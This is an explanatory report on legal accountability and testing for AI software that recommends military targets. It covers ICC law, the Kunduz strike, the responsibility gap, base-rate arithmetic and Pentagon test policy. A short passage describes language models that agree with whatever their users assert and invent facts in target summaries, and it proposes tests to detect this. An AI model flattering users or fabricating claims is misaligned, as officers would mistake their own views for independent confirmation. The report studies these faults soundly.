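Suppose the detector in the repair-yard example was wrong. The two "rocket trucks" were well-drilling rigs, the metal tubes were drainpipes, and the bomb killed three mechanics. A colonel who wanted more targets had ordered technicians to lower the detector's threshold from 80 to 60, and the rigs scored 68. An analyst accepted the detection after 20 seconds, and a commander approved the yard as one line on a list of forty. The company that made the detector had tested it mostly on pictures of open desert, with few drilling rigs in them. All of them contributed to the deaths, but the law applies different tests to each, and possibly none of them committed a crime.

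### The person who approves the target

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under the statute's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, the court can normally convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. A mistake about the facts is a defense if it means the accused lacked either. Hathaway and Khan (2024) explain in *"Mistakes" in War* that even an unreasonable belief is enough if it is honest. If a commander honestly thought a yard was a rocket store, the ICC would have to acquit him, however carelessly he read the target list. In the Katanga case, the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

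Some other courts have used a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessly attacking civilians is a war crime, though negligence is not enough. A reckless attacker knows there is a real chance the target is civilian and accepts that risk. The ICRC also counts recklessness as enough, and Hathaway and Khan conclude that it can suffice for war crimes outside the Rome Statute. In their view, the stricter ICC test suits a court of last resort and doesn't limit what other courts may punish.

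Under the recklessness test, the commander's guilt depends on what he knew. If he knew that the lower threshold had filled the list with doubtful targets and that nobody had checked the yard against recent drone pictures, a prosecutor could call him reckless. If he believed the detector was right 99 percent of the time, he was negligent at most. Commanders therefore have a legal incentive not to ask about error rates. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, complains that militaries avoid accountability by saying they "believed" a system was reliable. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the legal scholar Marta Bo argued in 2021 that even a test like recklessness might not be met in most cases where people work with targeting software. One reason is that the software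 changes the conditions in which people form their beliefs.

Planned strikes are in one respect easier to prosecute than hurried ones, because an officer who approves buildings from a list usually has time to reflect. Hathaway and Khan cite Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, who describes the typical reckless commander as someone who had that time but did not care whether targets were military or civilian.

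In *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016), Jens Ohlin objects to treating recklessness as a form of intent. He worries that a commander who bombs a real rocket store, knowing that a neighbor will die, would then be guilty of attacking civilians even if the harm was proportionate. He would prefer a new crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate issue. They have a point, since a court could punish recklessness about what the target is without punishing every commander who foresees harm to people near a lawful target. But a separate crime would be clearer to the soldiers who have to obey the law.

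### Commanders higher up

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so this test looks much easier to meet. But it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the analyst and the commander made honest mistakes, there was no crime for their general to prevent, even if staff had warned the general that nobody was checking the list. The detector's mistake does not count either, because software is not a subordinate.

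The colonel who lowered the threshold might be guilty because of his own order. Suppose one in ten of the targets that the lower threshold added was civilian. The colonel could reasonably think any one of them was probably military. But if the army attacked 100 of them, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 100 were military would be about one in 38,000. He would be almost certain that his order would lead to attacks on civilians, though he wouldn't know which targets were civilian.

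Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that this describes the colonel. His lawyer would reply that he wanted every attack to hit a military target, and that the crime requires an intention to make civilians the object of attack. The lawyer would probably win at the ICC, but the colonel's conduct fits recklessness well. Courts have not yet settled such questions. Bo (2025) wrote in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes committed with AI-enabled targeting systems.

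### The state and its own discipline

A state answers for what its armed forces do. Under a 1907 Hague convention, it may owe compensation if they violate the laws of war. A claimant must show a breach but need not prove that any particular person had a guilty mind. If the army could have looked at a fresh picture of the yard and didn't, it failed to take a feasible precaution, and the state is responsible even if nobody committed a crime. There was probably no breach if the army made every feasible check and was still deceived.

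Hathaway and Khan would put more weight on states' duty to fix systems that produce repeated mistakes, because punishing individuals does not repair a faulty procedure. This approach suits advisory software, since one badly chosen threshold can affect thousands of targets. But the duty is hard to enforce. The mechanics' families could rarely sue, because states are generally immune in foreign courts for what their forces do in war, and American law bars claims against the government arising from wartime combat.

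Military discipline has the lowest bar for liability. Under American military law, service members commit dereliction of duty if they negligently fail to perform a duty they knew, or should have known, they had. The analyst could be punished for skipping a required comparison with a recent picture. If the instructions required only a 20-second glance, the analyst did what the army wanted. The colonel could be disciplined for changing the threshold without authority. An army that never wrote down who had to check what would struggle to punish anyone.

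### Developers and suppliers

The ICC tries only individuals, so it could not try the company that made the detector. It could convict the company's engineers of assisting a crime only if they provided the means "for the purpose of facilitating" it, but their purpose was to find rocket trucks. Some courts have a lower standard. The Special Court for Sierra Leone held that a person can aid a crime by knowingly contributing to it, even without wanting it to happen. Under either standard, there must still be a crime, and there may not be one if everyone in the army made an honest mistake.

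In a civil case, the usual question is whether the maker was careless or failed to warn its customer. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that if a manufacturer has made a weapon's limits clear, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway. Similarly, a 1988 US Supreme Court decision protects military suppliers from claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of and the government did not. Under this test, the detector's maker would need to have told the army about the desert pictures.

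Even a supplier that gave no warning might avoid liability for deaths in combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. The army may therefore be the only party with real power over a supplier, through its contracts.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

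An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how these forms of responsibility work without AI. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma center run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) and killed 42 people. The intended target was an insurgent-controlled building about 400 meters away.

After the crew took evasive action because of ground fire, the gunship's targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for the target building by eye and chose the hospital. According to Ohlin's summary of the inquiry, the crew either had no list of protected sites on board or failed to check it, and headquarters did not compare the coordinates with its own list. MSF staff called and texted the military once the attack began, but it continued for a substantial time.

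The inquiry interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016). It blamed human errors, made worse by process and equipment failures. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military did not call this a war crime because none of those personnel knew the building was a hospital. Investigators called the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist" (The Recorder, 2016).

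Sixteen people received administrative punishments for the attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital. One officer was suspended from command and ordered out of Afghanistan, six people received counseling, seven received letters of reprimand, and two had to retrain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). According to CENTCOM, however, five people left the theater. Nobody faced a court-martial, although CBS News noted that administrative punishments like these can end a career. The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families.

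Ohlin thought a prosecutor could plausibly argue recklessness, but not under the Rome Statute as it stands. The Kunduz strike had much of what people fear from AI: a faulty machine, several people who each missed a chance to catch the mistake, and no criminal trial. Yet better decision support might have prevented the strike. Afterward, the military loaded its database of protected sites onto aircraft before takeoff.

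### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that AI creates a deeper problem, in which nobody deserves the blame even if investigators know everything that happened. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. With ordinary machines, the operator has this control as long as the machine works as its manual describes. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible.
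3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, and nobody can read what a neural network has learned, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. So for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, so it would have to deal with the gap.

Sparrow applied a similar idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. His argument also has four steps:

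1. A war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe at least this much to the people they kill.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they were not negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander is not responsible either, if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.

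Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. One could still hold the commander responsible, but he thought that would be unfair. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that responsibility is not the crucial moral question and that using such weapons can be permissible.

### Whether the gap remains when a person approves

Neither argument fits the repair yard well, because a person chose to attack it. Both philosophers considered human approval. Matthias discussed software that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejected the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis, because the software was meant for places with no expert. He added that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do. Sparrow thought requiring human approval would avoid his dilemma for a time, but that a version of it would return when a pilot relied on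 AI to identify targets.

This objection has some force. An analyst who sees only the detector's box and a blurred picture controls whether the yard goes on the list but may have no way to find out that the trucks are drilling rigs. Blaming the analyst for not knowing would be unfair. But other people decided that one blurred picture was enough, and they could have required a second source.

Matthias's third premise is also doubtful for many advisory systems. A detector need not keep learning after its makers release it, and when they retrain it, someone decides to install the new version. Perhaps nobody can predict its answer for a particular truck, but testers can estimate how often it is wrong. People are often responsible for risks they know only as averages, though Matthias thought such statistics were no help in assigning responsibility because they do not rule out errors. Sparrow accepts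 that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. An officer who orders strikes from a list in which 10 percent of the targets are wrong is in much the same position.

So when software advises on a strike, there is usually someone who could be responsible for it. It is harder to prove who knew what and to deal with blame that is spread across many people. The colonel may have lowered the threshold because he expected analysts to catch mistakes. The analyst may have trusted the detector's tests, and the commander may have trusted the analyst. If each of them honestly believed this, nobody was reckless, even though together they let a bad target through. Hathaway and Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe strikes after which "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible".

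The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing gap when soldiers make mistakes. Bo replies that armies and courts should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. The Kunduz strike supports both arguments, because it shows that the gap can exist without AI, and because several of the mistakes there were ordinary failures to check a list, which an army can correct.

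### The last person to click

Blame for a wrong strike can be spread too thinly, but it can also fall entirely on the wrong person. Bo cites research by Madeleine Elish on aviation accidents, which found that pilots kept getting the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo also cites Jonathan Kwik, who calls a human error "forced" if earlier faults in the system made it inevitable.

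The analyst at the repair yard could easily become a crumple zone. The click is recorded with the analyst's name and the time, while the lower threshold, the desert pictures and the demand for more targets came earlier, from more senior people. A fair investigator would ask what each person could have known and changed. That would also prevent an analyst who had an hour and never opened the target folder from unfairly blaming "the system".

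The Pentagon's position, an official told NOTUS, is that the people who operate AI tools and their commanders must answer for using them lawfully, and that the software is not responsible. The Pentagon is right about the software. Sparrow agrees that nobody can hold a machine responsible, and an officer should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming a computer.

But the official's phrase, "the human operator and the chain of command", could mean anyone from the analyst to the secretary of defense, so it doesn't establish who answers for a particular mistake. It also leaves out the officials who bought and tested the software, and the company that made it. After Minab, Palantir said the flawed data was not its responsibility. Accepting responsibility also means little without consequences. The Pentagon could accept full responsibility for the strike on the repair yard and still punish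 nobody or keep its findings secret.

### The records an investigator would need

Deciding fairly who among these people should answer for the strike requires evidence that an army may never have saved. The table lists the main records and what each could show about the yard.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Whether the error was new or an earlier version also made it |
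| The pictures and other inputs | Whether anyone could have told a drilling rig from a rocket truck |
| The score and the threshold | Whether the detection would have appeared at the old setting |
| What the analyst's screen showed | Whether it displayed the score of 68 or hid evidence against the target |
| Time spent and pages opened | Whether anybody looked beyond the first picture |
| A log of changes, with names | Who lowered the threshold, when, and on whose orders |

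With these records, an investigator could run the detector again. The rigs scored 68 and would not have reached the analyst at a threshold of 80, so the colonel's order was one cause of the strike. The investigator could also give ten other analysts the same screen and the same 20 seconds. If nine accepted the detection, the fault lies mainly in the procedure. Bo warns that the opacity of some AI may make it impossible to establish causation. Rerunning the software could often show which change mattered, though it would not explain how the software works inside. A language model may produce a different summary on a second run, so the army has to save the text the officer read.

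Some records can mislead because they are incomplete. A log could show that an analyst spent 20 seconds on a target but leave out the hour the analyst spent discussing it with a colleague the day before. Investigators would still need to interview people, as they did after Kunduz.

Poor records are an old problem. Hathaway and Khan studied the US military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties and identified faults that included incomplete or inaccurate strike logs and units investigating themselves. AI adds more to record. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose the target.

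Even good records may be kept secret. The Kunduz investigators had full access to classified information, but much of their evidence was classified, and the published version left out the names of those involved. Viveros Álvarez writes that armed forces often refuse to disclose how their AI systems work or what data they were trained on, citing national security. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which features the detector uses could disguise a rocket truck as a drilling rig. But the secrecy also keeps evidence from the mechanics' families, and possibly from an analyst who wants to show that the screen was misleading.

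A supplier can block even the army's own investigators by treating its model and training data as trade secrets, or by deleting old versions when it releases new ones. The army can prevent this with a contract that requires the supplier to give investigators access and keep old versions, but it has to set these terms before it buys the software.

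## How to test a system that only recommends

The army in the repair-yard example could have learned before the strike that its detector confused well-drilling rigs with rocket trucks. It needed a few hundred pictures of drilling rigs and someone assigned to run them through the software. Such tests cost less than most weapons tests because they use up no missiles, and a computer can work through an archive of old pictures overnight. It is harder to determine the correct answer for each picture and whether results from the archive will hold in the next town.

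### Why a bomb is easier to test

Engineers test a guided bomb by dropping it on an old truck in plain view on a range and measuring how far from the truck it lands. Jamming and bad weather complicate the test, but after enough drops the engineers know roughly how accurate the bomb is.

It is hard to tell from a strike whether a program recommended the right target, because pictures of a bombed yard seldom show whether there were rockets inside. To find out, someone would have to search the rubble, often in territory the enemy holds. Staff learn even less about the targets the program missed, because nobody investigates a yard the program didn't list.

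Test results for a recommender also go out of date quickly as the enemy adapts, civilians move and developers install new versions. Civilians who flee their homes, for example, may start to move and use their phones much as fleeing fighters do. The number of wrong strikes also depends on who reads the recommendations, so the same software can be fairly safe in one headquarters and dangerous in another.

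The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable in practice, can change with a small change in the input, and depend on the training data in complex ways. Testers therefore struggle to generalize from the cases they tried to new ones. The Pentagon's developmental testing office says on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the methods and tools for this work are still emerging.

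A well-chosen sample of pictures can still show how often the software is wrong under stated conditions, even though nobody can test it on every possible picture of a truck.

### Precision, recall and calibration

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are true targets. Recall is the share of true targets that the system finds. A detector that flags one obvious rocket truck and misses 99 others has perfect precision but only 1 percent recall. If it flagged every vehicle in the country, it would find all 100 trucks, but its precision would be very low.

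Checking a sample of flagged names, as Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did with Lavender, can measure only precision. To measure recall, testers also need a set of true targets that they identified without the software.

A system is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the trucks that score 80 are rocket trucks. A badly calibrated system may still rank the trucks in the right order. In a region where 3 percent of people are fighters, a system that gave everyone a score of 3 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling fighters from civilians.

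### How 98.7 percent accuracy can produce a bad list

Suppose a program scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters. It finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Civilians | 9,700 | 960,300 | 970,000 |
| Total | 36,700 | 963,300 | 1,000,000 |

The program classifies 987,300 people correctly, or 98.7 percent, but 9,700 of the 36,700 people on its list, about 26 percent, are civilians. That share is high because the 1 percent error rate applies to civilians, who outnumber fighters 32 to 1. The overall accuracy figure is nearly worthless here, because a program that flagged nobody would be correct about 97 percent of the time.

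In symbols, let *p* be the share of fighters in the population, *r* the recall and *f* the share of civilians wrongly flagged. Then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The threshold changes *r* and *f*, and *p* depends on where the army uses the program. The next table varies all three, with invented but plausible figures for the two new thresholds.

| Case | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of list | Right overall |
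|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 98.7% |
| Higher threshold (finds 70%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 21,000 | 1,940 | 8% | 98.9% |
| Lower threshold (finds 95%, wrongly flags 3%) | 28,500 | 29,100 | 51% | 96.9% |
| Original threshold, 100,000 fighters | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% | 98.1% |
| Original threshold, 5,000 fighters | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% | 99.0% |

Lowering the threshold adds 1,500 fighters and 19,400 civilians to the list, about 13 civilians for each extra fighter. An officer who sees only that the list has grown by 20,900 names may mistake this for success.

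The last row is the most troubling. The software is unchanged and its overall accuracy has gone up, but more than two-thirds of the people on the list are civilians. This could happen if the army moved the program to a quieter province, or stayed in the same place after most of the fighters had left.

A supplier can also make the program look much better without lying. Suppose it tests the program on 500 known fighters and 500 known civilians. The program flags 450 of the fighters and five of the civilians, so the supplier can advertise 99 percent precision. Among the million people, precision is 74 percent. Viveros Álvarez warns that advertised success rates can also mislead because some systems keep learning from new data, which keeps changing their rates.

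Small tests also leave the error rate uncertain. If testers check 300 known civilians and the program wrongly flags three, their best estimate is 1 percent, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Applied to the million people, those rates would produce a list that is anywhere from 7 to 51 percent civilian. With 30,000 known civilians and 300 errors, the estimated civilian share narrows to about 24 to 29 percent. Records of confirmed civilians are therefore among the most valuable data an army can have.

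### Tests on the software alone

A test program should start with an audit of the data to establish where each training picture came from, who labeled it and how that person knew what it showed. At the repair yard, a simple count by terrain and vehicle type would have shown that most pictures were of open desert and few included drilling rigs. Wrong labels matter as much as missing pictures. If analysts labeled some trucks as rocket trucks because of a false rumor, a test that uses those labels will score the software as correct when it repeats the error.

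Testers then try the program on cases that its developers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it with the second and share the third with the testers. The fourth contains no examples from the others, and the testers keep it from the developers. It should represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

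Training and test data are easy to mix by mistake when they come from drone video. Two frames of a truck taken a second apart are almost identical, so if one is in the training data and the other is in the test, the software is tested on nearly the same image it was trained on. Dividing the video by place and date avoids this.

A test on foreign terrain uses data from a whole region or season that was left out of training. Developers might train a detector on three provinces, and testers would try it in a fourth. In an interview about Maven with the journalist Katrina Manson, GZERO Media (2026) noted that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another. Testers should report the results for each region or season separately, because averages hide them. A detector that finds 95 percent of trucks in clear weather and 45 percent in snow averages 90 percent if one picture in ten shows snow.

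After that, a red team, which plays the enemy, tries to fool the program with inflatable trucks, swapped phones or a rumor planted with two informants. The team should see the results and try again, as an enemy would. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy for weapons, and a target list needs them just as much. A red team could also copy an example from Viveros Álvarez, in which fighters misuse one ambulance and software might then start treating all ambulances as military objectives.

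Testers could also slip 50 outdated records into a target database, such as schools still labeled as barracks, and count how many the program catches. Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to catch such records before the Minab strike, and this test would have shown whether it did.

### Trials with people

The software's own error rate is only part of what an army needs to know. In a trial of the whole procedure, testers would give analysts target folders with known answers and decide at random who gets the software. Suppose there are 500 folders, of which 400 describe lawful targets and 100 describe mistakes. The results might look like this:

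| | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 300 | 15 |
| Software alone | 360 | 30 |
| Analysts with software | 350 | 28 |

These invented analysts approve more correct targets with the software than without it, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. Their review removed only two of the software's 30 errors, as the second and third rows show. An army that tested only the software would not discover this, and might assume that analysts who make only 15 mistakes on their own would catch most of the software's.

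The Department of Defense's manual supports this kind of trial. It requires evaluators to examine how the model interacts with the human-machine team, and it mentions workload, usability and physiological measurements of operators. But the conditions have to resemble war. If officers in the field have 20 seconds for each folder, a trial that gives participants an hour won't show how the officers will use the system. Testers should also imitate a commander who keeps asking for more targets, which the experiments on automation bias did not do.

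The next step is silent running, in which the program receives live data and produces its list, but the officers who choose targets do not see it. Testers later compare the list with the officers' choices. This exposes faults that tests on archived data miss, such as a sensor feed that arrives late, without letting the software influence any strike.

In silent running, testers shouldn't treat the analysts' decisions as the right answers, because if the software and the analysts rely on the same bad report, they will agree and both be wrong. Suppose they agree on 1,800 of 2,000 sites in a month. A separate team should investigate the 200 disagreements and a random 100 of the agreements. If four of those 100 turn out to be mistakes, there are probably about 70 shared mistakes among the 1,800, none of which testers would have found by only comparing the two lists.

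Armies can do all this in peacetime, when a month's delay does little harm. In wartime they may be tempted to skip it and learn from using the systems. Viveros Álvarez complains that militaries are already testing these systems on real battlefields.

### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Once officers use the program, their corrections provide data for testing it. CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels that Maven's AI produces, and each label they reject is evidence of a false positive. But a unit can't use these rejections to find trucks that Maven never labeled or errors that the analysts also missed. To find those, it has to draw random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases and collect fresh evidence on them, preferably before a strike, because the evidence may be gone afterward.

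The army can also get early warning of a problem by tracking how many people the program flags. The program in the base-rate example flags 3.7 percent of the population. If it flags 6 percent the next month at the same threshold, something has changed, perhaps the software or how civilians behave. The army should decide in advance how large a change will make it stop using the list, because stopping will be hardest in the middle of a campaign.

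Every update needs a new test, and testers should compare the versions case by case because the total number of errors can fall even as new ones appear. A new version might fix 50 old mistakes and make 45 new ones. The total falls by five, but there are now 45 wrong targets that no reviewer has seen before. Testers also have to keep adding new cases, since developers who repeatedly see their scores on the same hidden test will gradually fit the software to it. The manual therefore calls for the independent data to grow over time and for testing to continue during operations.

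### What language models add

Precision and recall suit software that answers yes or no. A language model that summarizes a target folder writes paragraphs, so testers have to break each summary into separate statements and check each one against the records. If a summary contains 20 statements and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being invented, about 18 percent of summaries will include at least one invention. Testers also have to look for omissions, such as a record that farmers bring their trucks to a yard being considered as a target.

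Testers can catch made-up claims most easily when the model has to cite its source. With the design for Brazilian Air Force analysts, a tester can compare the model's explanation with the passage of doctrine it retrieved. A claim that six months of phone calls suggest a courier network is much harder to check.

Language models also tend to agree with their users. Testers can measure this by submitting the same folder twice, first asking the model to confirm that the yard stores rockets and then asking it to confirm that the yard is an ordinary business. If the model confirms both, its agreement is not evidence for either. This fault is especially harmful in targeting because officers may mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion.

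Wording can subtly affect a model's answer, so testers should ask the same question in ten different forms. They should also ask each form several times, because a model may give different answers to identical wording. A program that recommends a strike in seven of the ten forms should not give an officer a confident yes.

A model that chooses sensible actions in a simulated crisis, like the one in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, could still misreport what is in a folder. Armies need to test for that too, as the false report about a Chinese ship shows.

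The Pentagon's main test guidance largely omits generative AI. The operational-test manual does not apply to it, though an update is planned for when procedures mature. The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testing leaves the subject to later editions. Yet language models are already part of Maven. According to Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), they raised the number of targets Maven could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. If 2 percent of the targets were wrong in both cases, daily errors would rise from 20 to 100.

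### What the public knows about Maven's accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from press accounts in early 2024, which said it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy reportedly fell to around 30 percent. These figures predate the current language models and several years of work on computer vision, so they do not show how well Maven performs now.

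The figures are incomplete even as history. They seem to measure how often Maven recognized an object that was there, and they leave out how often it drew a box around something harmless. They also don't show that Maven was less useful than the analysts. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a month's satellite pictures, and the analysts have time for a fifth of the pictures. If they recognize 84 percent of the tanks in those pictures, they find 168. Software that recognizes 60 percent but looks at every picture finds 600. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) makes the general point, in a collection on autonomy, that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. The analysts still have to check what the software finds, and nobody can judge how much work that is without the number of false alarms.

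No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. The newer numbers from officials and reporters cover speed, users and targets struck. The Pentagon may well have better measurements it keeps secret. But it could publish an error rate, or at least who measured it and how, without listing the conditions in which Maven fails.

### The Pentagon's testers and their budget

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for independently evaluating most large programs, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning rifles in Vietnam. The office's manual on AI testing applies to AI-enabled systems that the department buys through its normal acquisition channels, whether or not they are weapons. That should include a program that produces target lists, unless it relies on generative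 AI. The manual supplies much of the procedure that the department's AI Ethical Principles lack.

The Pentagon may soon have too few people to do this testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, saying it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He thought the office slowed the delivery of good weapons. Former senior officials replied that the military would get weapons faster but lose an independent check on them.

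The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, add up to 89 authorized civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the same review but gives the starting figure as 126. The testing office oversaw 265 programs in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

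Funding for this testing could also shrink. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, requests $112.4 million for operational testing in fiscal year 2027, two-thirds less than the $336.1 million Congress provided for 2026 (*RDT&E Programs (R-1)*, 2026). Congress may not approve the cut, since for 2026 it gave the testing office nearly as much as the office had spent the year before. Meanwhile, a Senate committee's draft defense bill would give the same office more testing to do (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

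According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, the reorganization also ended the support of a contractor that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff had no central access to the data for about two months. The letter also says that by July 31, 2026, the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. It cites the GAO's concern that the military services might be using faster acquisition routes to avoid operational tests. The testing office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 projects on one such route.

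An independent tester matters more for a recommender than for most weapons. Soldiers will notice a missile that keeps missing, even if the official report is favorable, but people using a target list that is wrong a quarter of the time may never find out unless somebody checks. Hegseth is right that independent testing takes time, and delaying a program can also lead to deaths.

### Two sets of deadlines

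Congress has ordered a broader assessment of the military's AI. Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) observe in *The NDAA* that Congress set no minimum performance level, so the Pentagon can largely choose its own standard.

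A major system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, excluding systems still in research. That easily includes Maven but would exclude a program that 40 special-operations analysts use to pick targets, even though its errors could be just as deadly. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also think the timetable is slow, since new models come out many times a year. In his strategy memorandum of January 2026, which they quote, Hegseth held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

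President Trump set a much shorter deadline in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods before publication "where appropriate". No public version appeared to be available by early December. The agencies may have met the deadline with a classified document, or they may be late, as the Pentagon is with the public text of Directive 3000.09.

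The memorandum's order covers more than weapons, so the methods could apply directly to target lists. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. A range could give testers a mock town where they know which trucks carry rockets, which they usually lack when testing recommenders.

The NSA has a key role in a voluntary government program for testing AI companies' models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such tests could reveal that a model invents facts or is easy to deceive, but they cannot show how often a particular headquarters will approve a wrong target, because that also depends on its data, its threshold and how much time its analysts have.

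## Proposals to extend the rules to advisory systems

The United States could regulate AI that recommends targets by widening Directive 3000.09, writing a separate policy, passing a law, or putting limits into the military's software contracts. Officials, lawmakers and one AI company pursued versions of all four in 2026.

| Option | What it would cover | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
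| Widen Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department programs that fit a new definition | Pentagon officials, who could also grant waivers | Staff time for tests and reviews |
| Write a separate policy | Defense programs, and those of the CIA and other agencies if the White House orders it | The head of each agency | Two sets of rules, and disputes over which applies |
| Legislate | Whatever Congress defines | The Pentagon from day to day, and Congress through reports, hearings and money | Slow to pass and slow to correct |
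| Limit use by contract | One supplier's product | Whichever side wrote the limit | A lost supplier, or a tool that becomes unavailable during a war |

### What an amended directive would have to change

The shortest amendment would add software that recommends targets to the list of things the directive covers. That would end the argument over whether such software counts as a "weapon system". The software would then have to meet the same basic requirements as a guided bomb, such as realistic testing.

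The Pentagon would also have to change what it tests for. The tests are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", but the commander intended to bomb the yard. The definition of that term would have to include force against a target that was not what the software had described.

Senior review would add the most work. Suppose the department has 200 programs that recommend targets, and each is updated every month. Three senior officials would have to review 2,400 files a year, or nearly ten every working day. They would soon be approving files without reading them, as critics say already happens with target lists.

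Applying only the basic duties would avoid this, but it would still take people. At 40 hours of testing per update, the same programs would need about 50 full-time testers, more than all the civilian posts at the Pentagon's shrunken testing office. (The military services have testers of their own, who would do much of the work.)

The secretary of defense can also amend or rescind a directive without approval from outside the department, and no version of it would bind the CIA.

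### The June 2026 memorandum and the guidance it repealed

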